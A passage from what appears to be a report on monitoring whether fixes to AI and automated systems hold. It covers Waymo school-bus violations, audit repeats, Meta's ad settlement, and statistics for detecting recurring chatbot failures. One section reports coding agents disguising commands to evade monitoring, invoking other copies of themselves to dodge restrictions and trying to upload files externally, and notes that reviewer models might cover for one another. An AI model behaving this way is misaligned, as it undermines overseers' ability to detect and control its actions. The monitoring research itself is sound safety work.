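| Mid-January 2026 | The district reports further violations, including one on 12 January | 24 |

The first figure is based on a letter in which Austin ISD counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. In one, a taxi drove past the bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

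Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) dates the software update to 17 November, so some or all of the five violations may have happened after Waymo's assurance but before the update. They show that the assurance was premature, but they are weak evidence that the update failed, though news reports often treated them as proof. The violation on 1 December, after the update, is better evidence. A district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* said it showed that the mid-November changes had not resolved the problem.

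Waymo had found a software fault that could make a taxi slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. The company believed its update made the taxis better than human drivers in this situation, but it still recalled the software in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Violations continued after the recall too. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's total as 24 by mid-January, while Education Week (2026) gives it as 23 on 23 January, when the NTSB opened an investigation.

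These counts show that the hazard remained after both fixes, but it is harder to tell whether the fixes reduced it. The district calculated an average of 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November. Allowing for the holidays, there were perhaps five or six weeks of school from then until mid-January, so the earlier pace would have produced about eight violations. The district recorded four or five. The fixes may have helped, but a drop this small could easily be due to chance.

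The weekly count of violations also depends on the number of taxis. If Waymo's taxis in Austin met stopped school buses 100 times a week, 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 1.5%, but if they met them 1,000 times, it would be 0.15%. A growing fleet meets more buses, so the count could stay level while the rate fell. If Waymo ran fewer taxis over the winter, the count could fall even though each taxi was as likely as before to pass a stopped bus.

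Waymo has given only part of the missing figure. It said that its system safely handles "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country and that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision (Carrier Management, 2026). Dividing the Austin violations by national encounters would make the failure look rarer than it was, because the count would leave out violations in other cities. A local television station found at least six in Atlanta, School Bus Fleet reports. To support its comparison with human drivers, Waymo would also need to show how often they pass stopped buses per encounter in the same places.

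The district could document the failure but could not stop it. It asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road during the hours listed in Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo continued to operate, and the district repeated its request in January. A pause during those hours would have protected children while the engineers worked, but it would have made the taxi service worse. Like Anthropic's pause, it would also have produced no evidence on whether the fix worked.

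NHTSA can press a company to issue another recall and, if necessary, order one. The NTSB has no such power, but it investigates causes and recommends changes. The NTSB's investigation was still open in September 2026 and covered the January violations, one of which involved a bus on a special-needs route. NHTSA's investigation has no publicly known outcome either. The district's cameras had shown within weeks that the problem remained, long before the federal investigation could establish why.

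### Repeating an audit

Researchers with no official role can check a fix if the product is open to customers. The classic example is *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a study of face analysis software. An earlier audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), had tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

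Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through newer versions of the products from the three companies named in the first audit. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the first three companies. The error rate for the same group was 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos.

The comparison suggests that publicly naming companies made them improve. It can't prove this, because the companies to name weren't chosen at random, and the three that were named may have been planning better versions anyway. Because the portraits were reused, a change in the test could not explain the fall. Changes in the test do make OpenAI's successive figures on conversations with people in distress hard to compare. But as with OpenAI's replay of the July attack, good results on a known test may not carry over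 to new cases, which here means other people's faces.

Government testers can get deeper access if the company cooperates. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reported security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI wrote that September that it had fixed them within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again. This was a better check than a developer's own test alone, because people who have found a flaw are well placed to judge whether a repair covers more than the example they reported. But the retesting depended on OpenAI's agreement, and neither agency could order a repair or measure how often the same failures occurred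 in customers' conversations.

### Court supervision of Meta's housing advertisements

A settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department came closer to recurrence monitoring, because it required regular measurements of ordinary use for years after the fix. The department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that the company's advertising system discriminated against Facebook users in housing. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed. The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the obligation to change the system mattered more.

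The case concerned how Meta selects who sees an advertisement, a step that advertisers don't control. A landlord might choose to advertise to every adult in a city, but Meta's algorithms select which of those adults see the advertisement, partly by predicting who will find it relevant. If the algorithms rely on information related to sex or race, the people who see it may differ from the people the landlord chose. The Justice Department calls the chosen group the eligible audience and the people who saw the advertisement the actual audience.

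Variance is the settlement's measure of the difference between these audiences. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience for a flat but receive 42% of its showings, the variance for sex is 8%, because that share of showings would have to go to women instead of men for the two audiences to match. With more than two groups, as for race, the variance is likewise the share of the audience that would have to shift between groups.

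Meta built a program, the Variance Reduction System, to reduce these differences. In January 2023 the company and the department agreed on targets that became stricter in stages. By the end of that year, the variance had to be 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of the advertisements covered, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81.0% of them. The targets covered the vast majority of housing advertisements on Meta's platforms, but they allowed almost one in five to exceed the limit for estimated race or ethnicity. For housing advertisements, Meta also stopped using a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience.

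Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked each of Meta's compliance reports. Meta proposed the firm, and the Justice Department consented. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* lists five Guidehouse reports, about four months apart, between June 2023 and October 2024. Meta had to supply the information needed to verify its results, and the court could settle disputes about which information was needed.

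For the first period, Guidehouse calculated the variance for each advertisement itself. It also examined how the method for estimating race and the random noise that protects users' privacy might affect the results. But the firm relied on data from Meta, and in at least one period it did not have the detailed records behind that data, so it supplemented its analysis with artificial data representing ten days of advertising. Artificial data can help test whether a calculation gives sensible results, but it can't show whether Meta's real records were complete.

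In one period beginning on 1 September, the variance for estimated race or ethnicity was 10% or less in 81.3% of the advertisements, just above the target for the end of 2023. It was 5% or less in 58.8% of them. The system was therefore meeting the agreed standard for race, but substantial differences remained in many individual advertisements.

A platform could meet the targets without more people hearing about housing. The measurements count showings, so it could make the two audiences match by showing an advertisement less often to the group that had been seeing it more. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined this gap between the settlement's terms and the actual reduction in discrimination. The researchers bought advertisements as ordinary customers and found that Meta's system reduced the variance but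 raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. Guidehouse's job was to verify the agreed measurements, which did not include costs of this kind.

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after the judgment. No public record of an extension has come to light, nor have any figures from Meta for the months since. The Justice Department's case page was last updated in January 2025, so it doesn't cover the later part of the supervision. It is therefore unclear whether Meta still runs the system for housing advertisements or whether the differences have returned. A single measurement a year after the oversight's end, using the same definitions, would answer the second question and take little work compared with building the system.

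Meta has since agreed to a ten-year framework for protecting young users, which a court approved in August 2026, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026). Meta and a committee of states will choose the auditor together, and the auditor will publish summaries and review Meta's plans for correcting serious gaps. These terms improve on the housing settlement, at least on paper, because they provide for longer monitoring and a procedure for further fixes.

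### Who can reopen the matter

The table compares the arrangements. The driving cases take up two rows because a regulator and a school district have such different powers.

| Case | Who observes | Main data | Duration | Power to require another fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot recall | NHTSA | Crash reports, its own tests and records from Tesla | No fixed end | Can seek or order a further recall |
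| Waymo and school buses | Austin's school district | Video from its buses | As long as the district checks the video | None, but it can alert regulators |
| Face analysis audit | Researchers | Results on a fixed set of portraits | Two rounds | None beyond publicity |
| Retests at OpenAI | US and UK institutes | Products and access that OpenAI provides | By agreement | None |
| Housing advertisements | Guidehouse, the Justice Department and a court | Data from Meta | Until June 2026 | The court could enforce the settlement |

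An agency with the power to act may not use it, and may be right not to. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the agency did so because the incidents were infrequent and caused only minor damage, and because Tesla had updated the software. The agency said that closing the case didn't mean it had found no defect existed, and it kept the right to act again. Closing the case seems proportionate for minor collisions with objects such as garage doors. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in July the agency closed another investigation, open since 2022, because it had found little demonstrated hazard to drivers.

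But a right to reopen an investigation is useful only if new evidence reaches the agency. After NHTSA closes an investigation, it depends largely on complaints and manufacturers' crash reports to learn that a failure has returned.

### How much can outsiders see?

Outsiders miss failures that leave no trace outside the company, such as a dangerous dose recommended in a private conversation. Even Reuters' retest of Grok couldn't measure how often ordinary users got past the restrictions. A company with access to its own logs can in principle detect and measure such failures much better.

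The Waymo case is good evidence against this objection. Waymo's taxis carry cameras and other sensors, and the company had far more data about their driving than the school district did. Yet it assured the district that updates were in place to resolve the issue, while the district's video showed that the taxis kept passing stopped buses. The district could also define failure simply and independently, because a stopped bus with its arm out is easy to recognise. Outside data can therefore disprove a company's claim even when they cover only a small part of what its system does.

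The Tesla case supports the reply less well. NHTSA knew of the 20 crashes mainly because a standing order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance, so the evidence was only partly independent of Tesla and depended on the company reporting promptly. Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla* says the agency found numerous reports that arrived several months or more after the crash, although the order allows one or five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Such a delay could make a recall look successful in its first months because the agency hadn't yet received the crash reports.

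The public sees even less than the agency. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a partly redacted filing in which Tesla confirms that driver assistance was engaged when a 2024 Model Y left a Missouri highway. One fatal crash can't show whether the recall worked, and redactions in such filings make it hard for outsiders even to decide which crashes to count.

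The failures in the driving cases also happen in public and often leave physical evidence. Most failures of chatbots and of agents inside a laboratory don't, so the developers' records matter more. Outsiders need either access to those records or the right to demand figures drawn from them, as NHTSA did with Tesla's mileage.

Even in Austin, finding out whether the fix worked requires data from both the school district and Waymo. The district knows how many violations its cameras recorded, and Waymo can count how often its taxis met a stopped school bus in the city. If Waymo published that count each week, and the district kept checking the same share of its buses, anyone could calculate a failure rate and see whether it fell after the recall.

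## How is monitoring for a repeated failure set up?

Before releasing a fix, a developer can decide what would count as the same failure, where to look for it and who should act if it returns. No standard procedure exists. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear exactly what to monitor or what to do after detecting an anomaly. But developers can still build a workable sequence of steps from reliability engineering and recent work on AI incidents. This section applies that sequence to the invented dosage chatbot, whose developer has added an instruction never to exceed the labelled dose of one painkiller.

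### Describing the failure

The company first has to decide how broadly to describe the failure condition. "Recommends too much of this painkiller" would leave out overdoses of sleeping pills, while "gives bad health advice" is so broad that two reviewers would often disagree about which replies count. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a useful test for grouping incidents: "would the same specific mechanism detect or prevent both incidents?" A program that compares every recommended dose with the drug's label would catch an overdose of either drug, so both belong in one count. It wouldn't catch the chatbot encouraging someone to stop taking insulin, so that failure needs a separate count.

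The answer depends on the mechanism the engineers have in mind. Retraining the chatbot to stay careful in long conversations might prevent both the overdoses and the advice about insulin. The company could therefore count dangerous doses, which reviewers can recognise reliably, and use the wider group of failures to decide what else to test.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review AI failures by recording each failure's trigger, mechanism, effect on the patient's care and correction. For the dosage chatbot, the trigger is a long conversation with a user in pain, the mechanism is probably a gradual weakening of safeguards, and the correction is a line about one drug. From these entries, the engineers can see that the correction doesn't address the mechanism, and they can list where the failure could still occur: with other drugs, in other languages, at businesses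 that use the model through the API, and among the company's own staff. They should revise the mechanism entry as they learn more, since it is still a guess.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives some evidence that this analysis is worthwhile. Wu runs a personal assistant built on language models and documented 22 incidents in which it failed while its automatic checks reported no problem. Every recurrence followed a fix that dealt only with the trigger. In one case, Wu repaired a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake in eight others. The evidence comes from a single system, and Wu classified the incidents together with an AI coding assistant, without independent reviewers.

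### Signals and their blind spots

The company should store the family's conversation as a regression test, along with variants that change the drug, the length of the conversation and the way the user describes the pain. Wu's records of 15 incidents show both the value and the limits of such tests. Wu judged that the system's existing checks could have given partial warning of two incidents but could not have fully caught any in advance. In 12 of the 15, those checks missed the failure because nobody had thought of testing for anything like it. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block the same kind of failure in 13 cases.

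Regression tests can also stop working without anyone noticing. Wu found 67 checks that had passed for months without running any code, because the program was looking for their instructions in the wrong place. Wu discovered the fault after deliberately breaking something that a new check should have caught, and seeing the check still pass. The dosage company can check its own tests in the same way by giving them a reply that contains a dangerous dose.

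Replay tests suit filters well, because the recording contains exactly what the filter would have received. They are less informative about a change to the chatbot itself, because once the new version answers differently, the recorded user's next message responds to something the new version never wrote. A good result is also weaker evidence if engineers built the monitor using the same incident, as in OpenAI's replay of the July attack.

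Reading a sample of real conversations is the most direct way to look for the failure. In Wu's system, people reading the output found roughly 70% of the silent failures. Tests found almost none, partly because Wu left out problems tests had caught early. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's messages as an ordinary user would.

Nobody can read 20,000 long conversations a week, so the dosage company would need a model to do most of the reading. Wu's model reviewer found real faults, including an invented claim, but it had two bugs and once reported that a text had been cut off when it hadn't. A reviewing model could also make the same mistake about a dose as the chatbot. A pharmacist should check the conversations the model flags and a random selection of those it passes, so that the company can estimate the share of failures the model catches. A weekly sample of 20,000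 can still miss a very rare failure. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a dangerous dose, the sample will usually contain none.

User reports can reveal a new variant quickly, but they are a poor measure of how often the failure happens. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that most people ignore pop-up surveys, and that those who respond are the unhappy ones. Reports are an even poorer measure for dangerous doses, because a user who trusts the answer has no reason to complain, and one who follows it may become too ill to do so.

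If the chatbot can also order medicine from a pharmacy, the company can count unusually large orders without interpreting any conversation. But a user who takes pills already in the house leaves no such record. Records can also be wrong. One of Wu's weekly jobs recorded that the language model had run even when the call to the model had failed. In another case, the computer's security settings blocked Wu's diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. The underlying backup failure went unresolved for 60 days.

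Reports from outside the company can reveal failures that its own users haven't encountered yet. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection of public reports about AI agents. Unlike more general databases, the collection requires details of each agent's design, how the failure happened and what controls were in place. A developer could look for cases similar to its own and turn them into tests. But workshop participants pointed out that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so the number of reports can rise just because journalists have become interested. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that collecting reports doesn't by itself reduce risk, and that the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

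### Comparing the rate before and after

Other industries have long used a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) to connect failures to repairs. *Leveraging Pre-trained Models for Failure Analysis Triplets Generation* (2022), a study of failure analysis in the semiconductor industry, describes it as a closed loop. Engineers collect failures from the laboratory and from ordinary operation in one database and sort them into categories to see which parts of the design need attention. An ordinary incident ticket ends with the repair, but in FRACAS, engineers add later failures to the same database so they can see whether that type of failure has become less common.

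Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply this procedure to AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They treat retraining, a policy change or a tighter restriction as a repair, and propose comparing the failure rate before and after it. As with Tesla's mileage, this requires a record of exposure, meaning how much people used the system. For an agent, exposure could be measured in hours of work or tool calls. Each record should also identify the version of the model and its tools, because evidence about one configuration may not apply to the next.

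For the dosage chatbot, the exposure is the number of long conversations about medication. Suppose the company still has these conversations from the month before the fix, and reviewers find a dangerous dose in 100 of a random sample of 20,000. After the fix, the same reviewers apply the same definition to another 20,000 and find 10. The rate has fallen from 5 per 1,000 to 0.5 per 1,000, so the fix has removed about 90% of the failures. Without the earlier sample, the company would know only that the failure still happens. It should draw that sample before its normal deletion schedule removes the records. If the records are already gone, it can run the old and new versions on the same test conversations, though this measures the failure rate in tests, not in real use.

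Pan and colleagues show why an apparent fall in failures needs careful checking. They studied test cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019, counting disengagements, in which a car leaves self-driving mode, per mile driven. Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month, which at first seemed to be weak evidence of improvement. But the monthly counts varied more than the simplest statistical model allows, and once the researchers accounted for this, chance could explain the trend. They concluded that it was more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress. The evidence for declines at Cruise and Pony AI, about 7% and 14% a month, remained stronger.

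This example tracks a gradual trend, not the effect of a particular repair. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a car can drive badly without anyone taking over. Pan and colleagues don't test their proposal on chatbots or agents. They write that the field still lacks a dataset linking failures in real use to exposure and to the system's state at the time.

### Alert levels and the authority to act

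The company can set its alert levels once it knows the rate after the fix. If a weekly sample of 20,000 contains an average of 10 dangerous doses, a count of 15 or more would occur by chance about once every 12 weeks, and false alarms at that level would soon annoy people. A count of 20 or more would occur by chance only about once in five or six years. The table below gives one possible set of levels, but a real company would choose its own according to how serious the harm is.

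| Finding | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed dangerous dose | Add the conversation to the regression tests and search for similar ones | Reviewer on duty |
| 20 or more in a weekly sample of 20,000 | Postpone new releases and have a pharmacist read an extra sample | Engineer responsible for the fix |
| 50 or more, or a credible report of injury | Stop giving doses in long conversations, or roll back the latest version | On-call manager, without further approval |
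| Fewer than 15,000 conversations reach the monitor | Treat the week's count as unreliable and repair the monitor | Engineer responsible for the monitor |

The last row guards against a fall in alerts that results only from lost coverage. The third row is probably the hardest to agree on. One participant in the NIST workshops asked who can act if monitoring finds anything. A company that hasn't decided this in advance will have to decide it during an emergency. An on-call manager who needs a director's permission to roll back a popular update may wait until morning.

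The alert also has to reach that manager. Wu's system was once down for nine hours while three separate alarms failed. One failed because a filter that held back messages at night also blocked the emergency channel. Wu concluded that an alarm should never depend on the system it monitors.

### OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described its large-scale monitoring of the coding agents its own staff use. The system looked for misbehaviour in general rather than the return of one failure, but both kinds of monitoring need the same parts. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The reviewing model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything an agent had seen and done, including its commands and written reasoning. The system ranked suspicious cases by severity and sent the more serious ones to a person within 30 minutes.

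The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past monitoring, calling other versions of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI reported no real cases of sabotage or scheming. One agent that had been asked the time hundreds of times began to reply with instructions to delete a folder of access keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to manipulate the user, although one could argue that the agent was trying to make the questions stop. If reviewers label such cases as confusion one month and manipulation the next, the manipulation count will rise even if the agents behave the same way.

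The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, and others. This is reassuring, but it measures recall only on failures that people had noticed. OpenAI said it also wanted to test the monitor against models trained to hide their reasoning. When a company uses its latest model to review agents built on similar models, the reviewer and the agents may share blind spots or, in the worst case, cover for one another. OpenAI partly addressed this by having several monitors, including older models, read each session.

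The missing 0.1% came mainly from custom or local setups, so it was not a random part of the traffic. The 99.9% figure covered only coding by staff. It left out evaluations like the one behind the July attack, which was a much larger gap. Thirty minutes is a reasonable time for a person to respond, but an agent can upload a file in seconds.

### Monitoring without reading everyone's conversations

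Unlike OpenAI, which was reading its own staff's work, the dosage company would be reading strangers' conversations about their pain and medication, which many of them would not want. Anthropic built a system called Clio partly to deal with this problem. It lets analysts study usage without reading raw conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

Clio first uses a model to note features of each conversation, such as its topic, while leaving out private details. Software then groups conversations with similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and a short summary for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information before analysts see the results. On 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An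 example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing spam, a pattern that would not have been visible in any single conversation.

The minimum group size protects individuals, but it can hide a rare failure. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives the example of Clio removing groups of fewer than 50 conversations. If the 10 dangerous conversations in the dosage company's sample formed their own group, they would be removed. More likely, they would end up in a large group of ordinary questions about medication, and the group's summary wouldn't mention them.

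The company could instead have the model record whether each conversation contained a dose above the label's limit, and publish only the total. This would preserve the rate, but engineers couldn't see which drugs were involved or check the model's judgements. Rao and colleagues describe another approach, monitoring entirely within the organisation under other privacy safeguards. For a hazard as serious as an overdose, a combination seems best. The company would use only totals for most conversations, but let a few trained staff read the flagged ones and a small sample of the rest, and record each time they did so.

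Summaries don't guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from them, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that formal mathematical guarantees are hard to apply to Clio's written descriptions. Their 2024 analysis also left out business customers and API users. A developer that excluded the same users would miss a failure that returned only in another company's product.

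### Should the monitor be able to stop the system?

Automatic shutdown can be much faster than waiting for a person to decide. In OpenAI's September incident, the automatic stop failed, and staff took far longer to end the run than the monitor had taken to flag it. People can also misjudge an alert, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

The main argument against automatic shutdown is the harm from false alarms. If 40% of a monitor's alerts are correct and each one takes the dosage chatbot offline, three out of five shutdowns will needlessly deprive people of accurate advice. Someone who wanted the service offline could also provoke alerts. Automatic corrections can introduce faults too. One of Wu's daily checks could correct the list of scheduled jobs, and a bug made it add the same duplicate entry three times before Wu limited it to reporting.

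Much of this disagreement disappears when small interventions are separated from large ones. Automatic action suits small interventions, such as blocking one reply or pausing one agent, because they cause little disruption and staff can reverse them. Pan and colleagues recommend fixed rules that block clearly prohibited actions, enforced by a component that the agent can't alter, with stronger responses as the severity rises. A named person should decide on large interventions. Taking a public chatbot offline, for example, affects far more people, and the evidence for doing so is usually a weekly count that a manager has time to examine.

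Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts, stopping is the default, but a person can overrule the monitor. The rule would be safer if the pause happened automatically when the 30 minutes ran out, provided that OpenAI regularly tested the automatic stop.

### Ending the watch period

Rao and colleagues list when to stop re-evaluating a model as an open question, including whether to stop when the developer withdraws it or releases a more powerful one. With a fixed watch period, staff know when they can return to other work, and the company doesn't keep reading private conversations indefinitely. Permanent monitors tend to deteriorate when nobody maintains them, as Wu's 67 empty checks did. Wu now prioritizes removing unnecessary complexity over adding protection.

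Permanent monitoring is easier to justify than a fixed period when a later change could undo the fix. The fix to Safari's code held for about three years, so six months of monitoring would have found no failure. Short periods are risky even when the failure returns immediately. Failures in Wu's system went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, so two weeks of monitoring would have missed the slowest to surface.

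A date alone is therefore a poor rule for ending close monitoring, because the chatbot may get little use or no updates before then. The dosage company could instead wait until it has sampled enough long medication conversations to detect the failure rate it is worried about, released at least two major model updates without a rise in that rate, and confirmed that the monitor still catches dangerous doses that engineers have planted. It could then cut the weekly sample from 20,000 conversations to 1,000 and keep running the regression tests on every version.

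The smaller sample would detect only a large increase, so the company should also decide in advance what will restart the full watch. A new base model, a feature such as voice mode or a credible outside report would each be a good reason. When the company ends the full watch, it should name someone to keep looking for these events after the rest of the team has moved to other work. The company shouldn't end the watch just because it has replaced the chatbot in its own app if other businesses still have the old version through the API.

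## How much evidence shows that a failure has stopped?

The dosage company plans to end its close watch once it has seen enough long medication conversations without a dangerous dose. The number it needs depends on how rare a failure it wants to rule out. The figures for the chatbot below are illustrations, but the same arithmetic applies to any system.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose a fraction p of long medication conversations contains a dangerous dose, and the outcome of one conversation has no effect on the next. The chance that one conversation is safe is 1 − p, so the chance that n conversations are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and the company reads 100 conversations, it has a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

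A clean run also limits how high the failure rate p could plausibly be. The usual measure is the 95% upper limit, the value of p at which a run of n conversations would have only a 5% chance of being clean, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The limit is therefore about 1% after 300 safe conversations and 0.01% after 30,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

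If the company finds no failures in its weekly sample of 20,000 conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/20,000, or 1.5 per 10,000. Users hold 100,000 such conversations a week, so up to about 15 of them could still contain a dangerous dose.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the company must read n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) conversations, where p is the share of conversations that contain the failure. If the monitor misses some failures, the company must multiply p by the monitor's recall, the fraction of failures it catches, which increases n.

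| True failure rate | Conversations needed with 100% recall | Conversations needed with 60% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 49 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 498 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 5 million |

Recall is also uncertain. If engineers plant 10 dangerous doses and the monitor catches six, its recall could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. At 26%, the company would need about 115,000 conversations to detect a rate of 1 in 10,000, rather than the 50,000 it would need at 60%. Planting 100 doses and catching 60 would narrow the range to between 50% and 70%, and planting the extra doses takes little work if software can insert them.

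### Sampling where the failure happens

These numbers apply only to conversations that meet the failure condition. If long conversations make up 1% of the chatbot's traffic, a random sample of 30,000 conversations will include only about 300 long ones. If all 300 are safe, the limit for long conversations is 3/300, or 1%. The company could truthfully report finding no dangerous doses in 30,000 conversations even if one in 150 long conversations contained one.

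Only 1% of conversations are long, so a random sample would have to include 3 million conversations to contain 30,000 long ones. Selecting conversations by length takes much less work, because software can measure length without anyone reading them. The company then has to weight the results by each group's share of traffic when it calculates an overall rate. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 long and 10,000 short conversations and find five dangerous doses, all in long ones. The rate in the sample is 1 in 4,000, but the best estimate for the whole service, after weighting, is 1 in 200,000. The most useful figure to publish is the rate in long conversations, 1 in 2,000, because it describes the risk to people in the family's situation.

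The tests need to vary, because running the family's conversation 30,000 times would set a tight limit on the failure rate for that conversation but not for others like it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

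### Why most alerts about a rare failure are false

Suppose the monitor checks 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 contain a dangerous dose. With 90% recall, it catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,900 safe conversations, or about 1,000. Reviewers therefore receive about 1,090 alerts, of which about 8% are real (the monitor's precision). At five minutes each, the alerts would take about 91 hours to read.

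False alarms can also hide the effect of a fix. If a fix removes 90 of the 100 failures, the monitor catches nine of the remaining 10 and still raises about 1,000 false alarms. Alerts therefore fall by only 7%, from about 1,090 to about 1,009. An update that raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would nearly double the alerts with no change in the chatbot's safety. The company should therefore track confirmed failures rather than alerts.

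A second, more careful check can remove most of the false alerts. If another model rereads the 1,090 alerts, keeps 95% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones, reviewers are left with about 86 real alerts and 10 false ones. Overall recall falls slightly, to about 86%. The benefit will be smaller if both models tend to misread the same conversations.

### Comparing counts before and after

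Suppose reviewers find 20 dangerous doses in 100,000 conversations before the fix and 10 in another 100,000 afterwards. The observed rate has halved, but the drop isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the fix had done nothing, each of the 30 failures would have been equally likely to occur in either period. Thirty tosses of a fair coin give a split of 20 to 10 or more uneven, in either direction, about 10% of the time.

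The company has too little evidence to tell whether the fix worked. The counts are compatible with anything from a 77% fall in the failure rate to a 7% rise. With more data at the same rates, such as 40 failures in 200,000 conversations before the fix and 20 in 200,000 after, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

The company can work out in advance how much data it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the 5% significance level, the expected difference between the two counts should be about 2.8 times its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies by chance. If failures fall from 2 to 1 per 10,000 conversations, and each period has n conversations, the expected difference is 0.0001n and its standard deviation is √(0.0003n). The difference reaches 2.8 standard deviations when n is about 235,000. Larger reductions take far less data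 to detect. In the earlier example, the fall from 100 to 10 failures in samples of 20,000 is clear evidence of a reduction of between 81% and 95%.

The choice of the earlier period can also make a fix look more effective than it was. Companies often make a fix after an unusually bad week, and the next week would probably have been better anyway. They can avoid crediting the fix with this improvement by comparing failures after the fix with those in several earlier months, or at least in weeks chosen before anyone saw the counts.

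### Checking every week without crying wolf

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is meant to be used once. If a company runs such a test on each week's new data for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Sequential tests solve this problem because they are designed for repeated checks.

A widely used method, the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), adds up small excesses that would look harmless in any single week. Its running total is Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k), where xₜ is this week's count, μ₀ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit h.

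After the fix, the dosage company normally averages 10 dangerous doses a week. With k set at 2 and h at 12, weekly counts of 14, 15, 13, 16, 14 and 15 would bring the running total to 2, 5, 6, 10, 12 and 15, triggering an alarm in the sixth week. None of these counts reaches the single-week alert level of 20. If the true average rose to 14, CUSUM would take about seven weeks to raise an alarm, compared with about 13 for the single-week level. Both methods would raise a false alarm only once in several years. Checking CUSUM every week doesn't make false alarms more frequent than planned, though one will occur if monitoring continues long enough.

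Another kind of sequential test limits the total chance of error and suits a single decision, such as whether the fix has worked. The company compares the claim that the rate is still 5 per 1,000, as before the fix, with the claim that it has fallen to 0.5 per 1,000. The score starts at 1. The company multiplies it by 0.9995/0.995, about 1.0045, after each safe conversation, because a safe conversation is slightly more likely if the rate has fallen. It divides the score by 10 after each dangerous dose, because a dangerous dose is ten times as likely if the rate hasn't changed.

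If the fix did nothing, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Staff can therefore check it as often as they like and stop as soon as it reaches 20. That takes 664 conversations if all are safe, and about 510 more for each dangerous dose. Staff will then have shown only that the rate is lower than before. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 still takes about 30,000 safe conversations.

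### Saving the pharmacist's time

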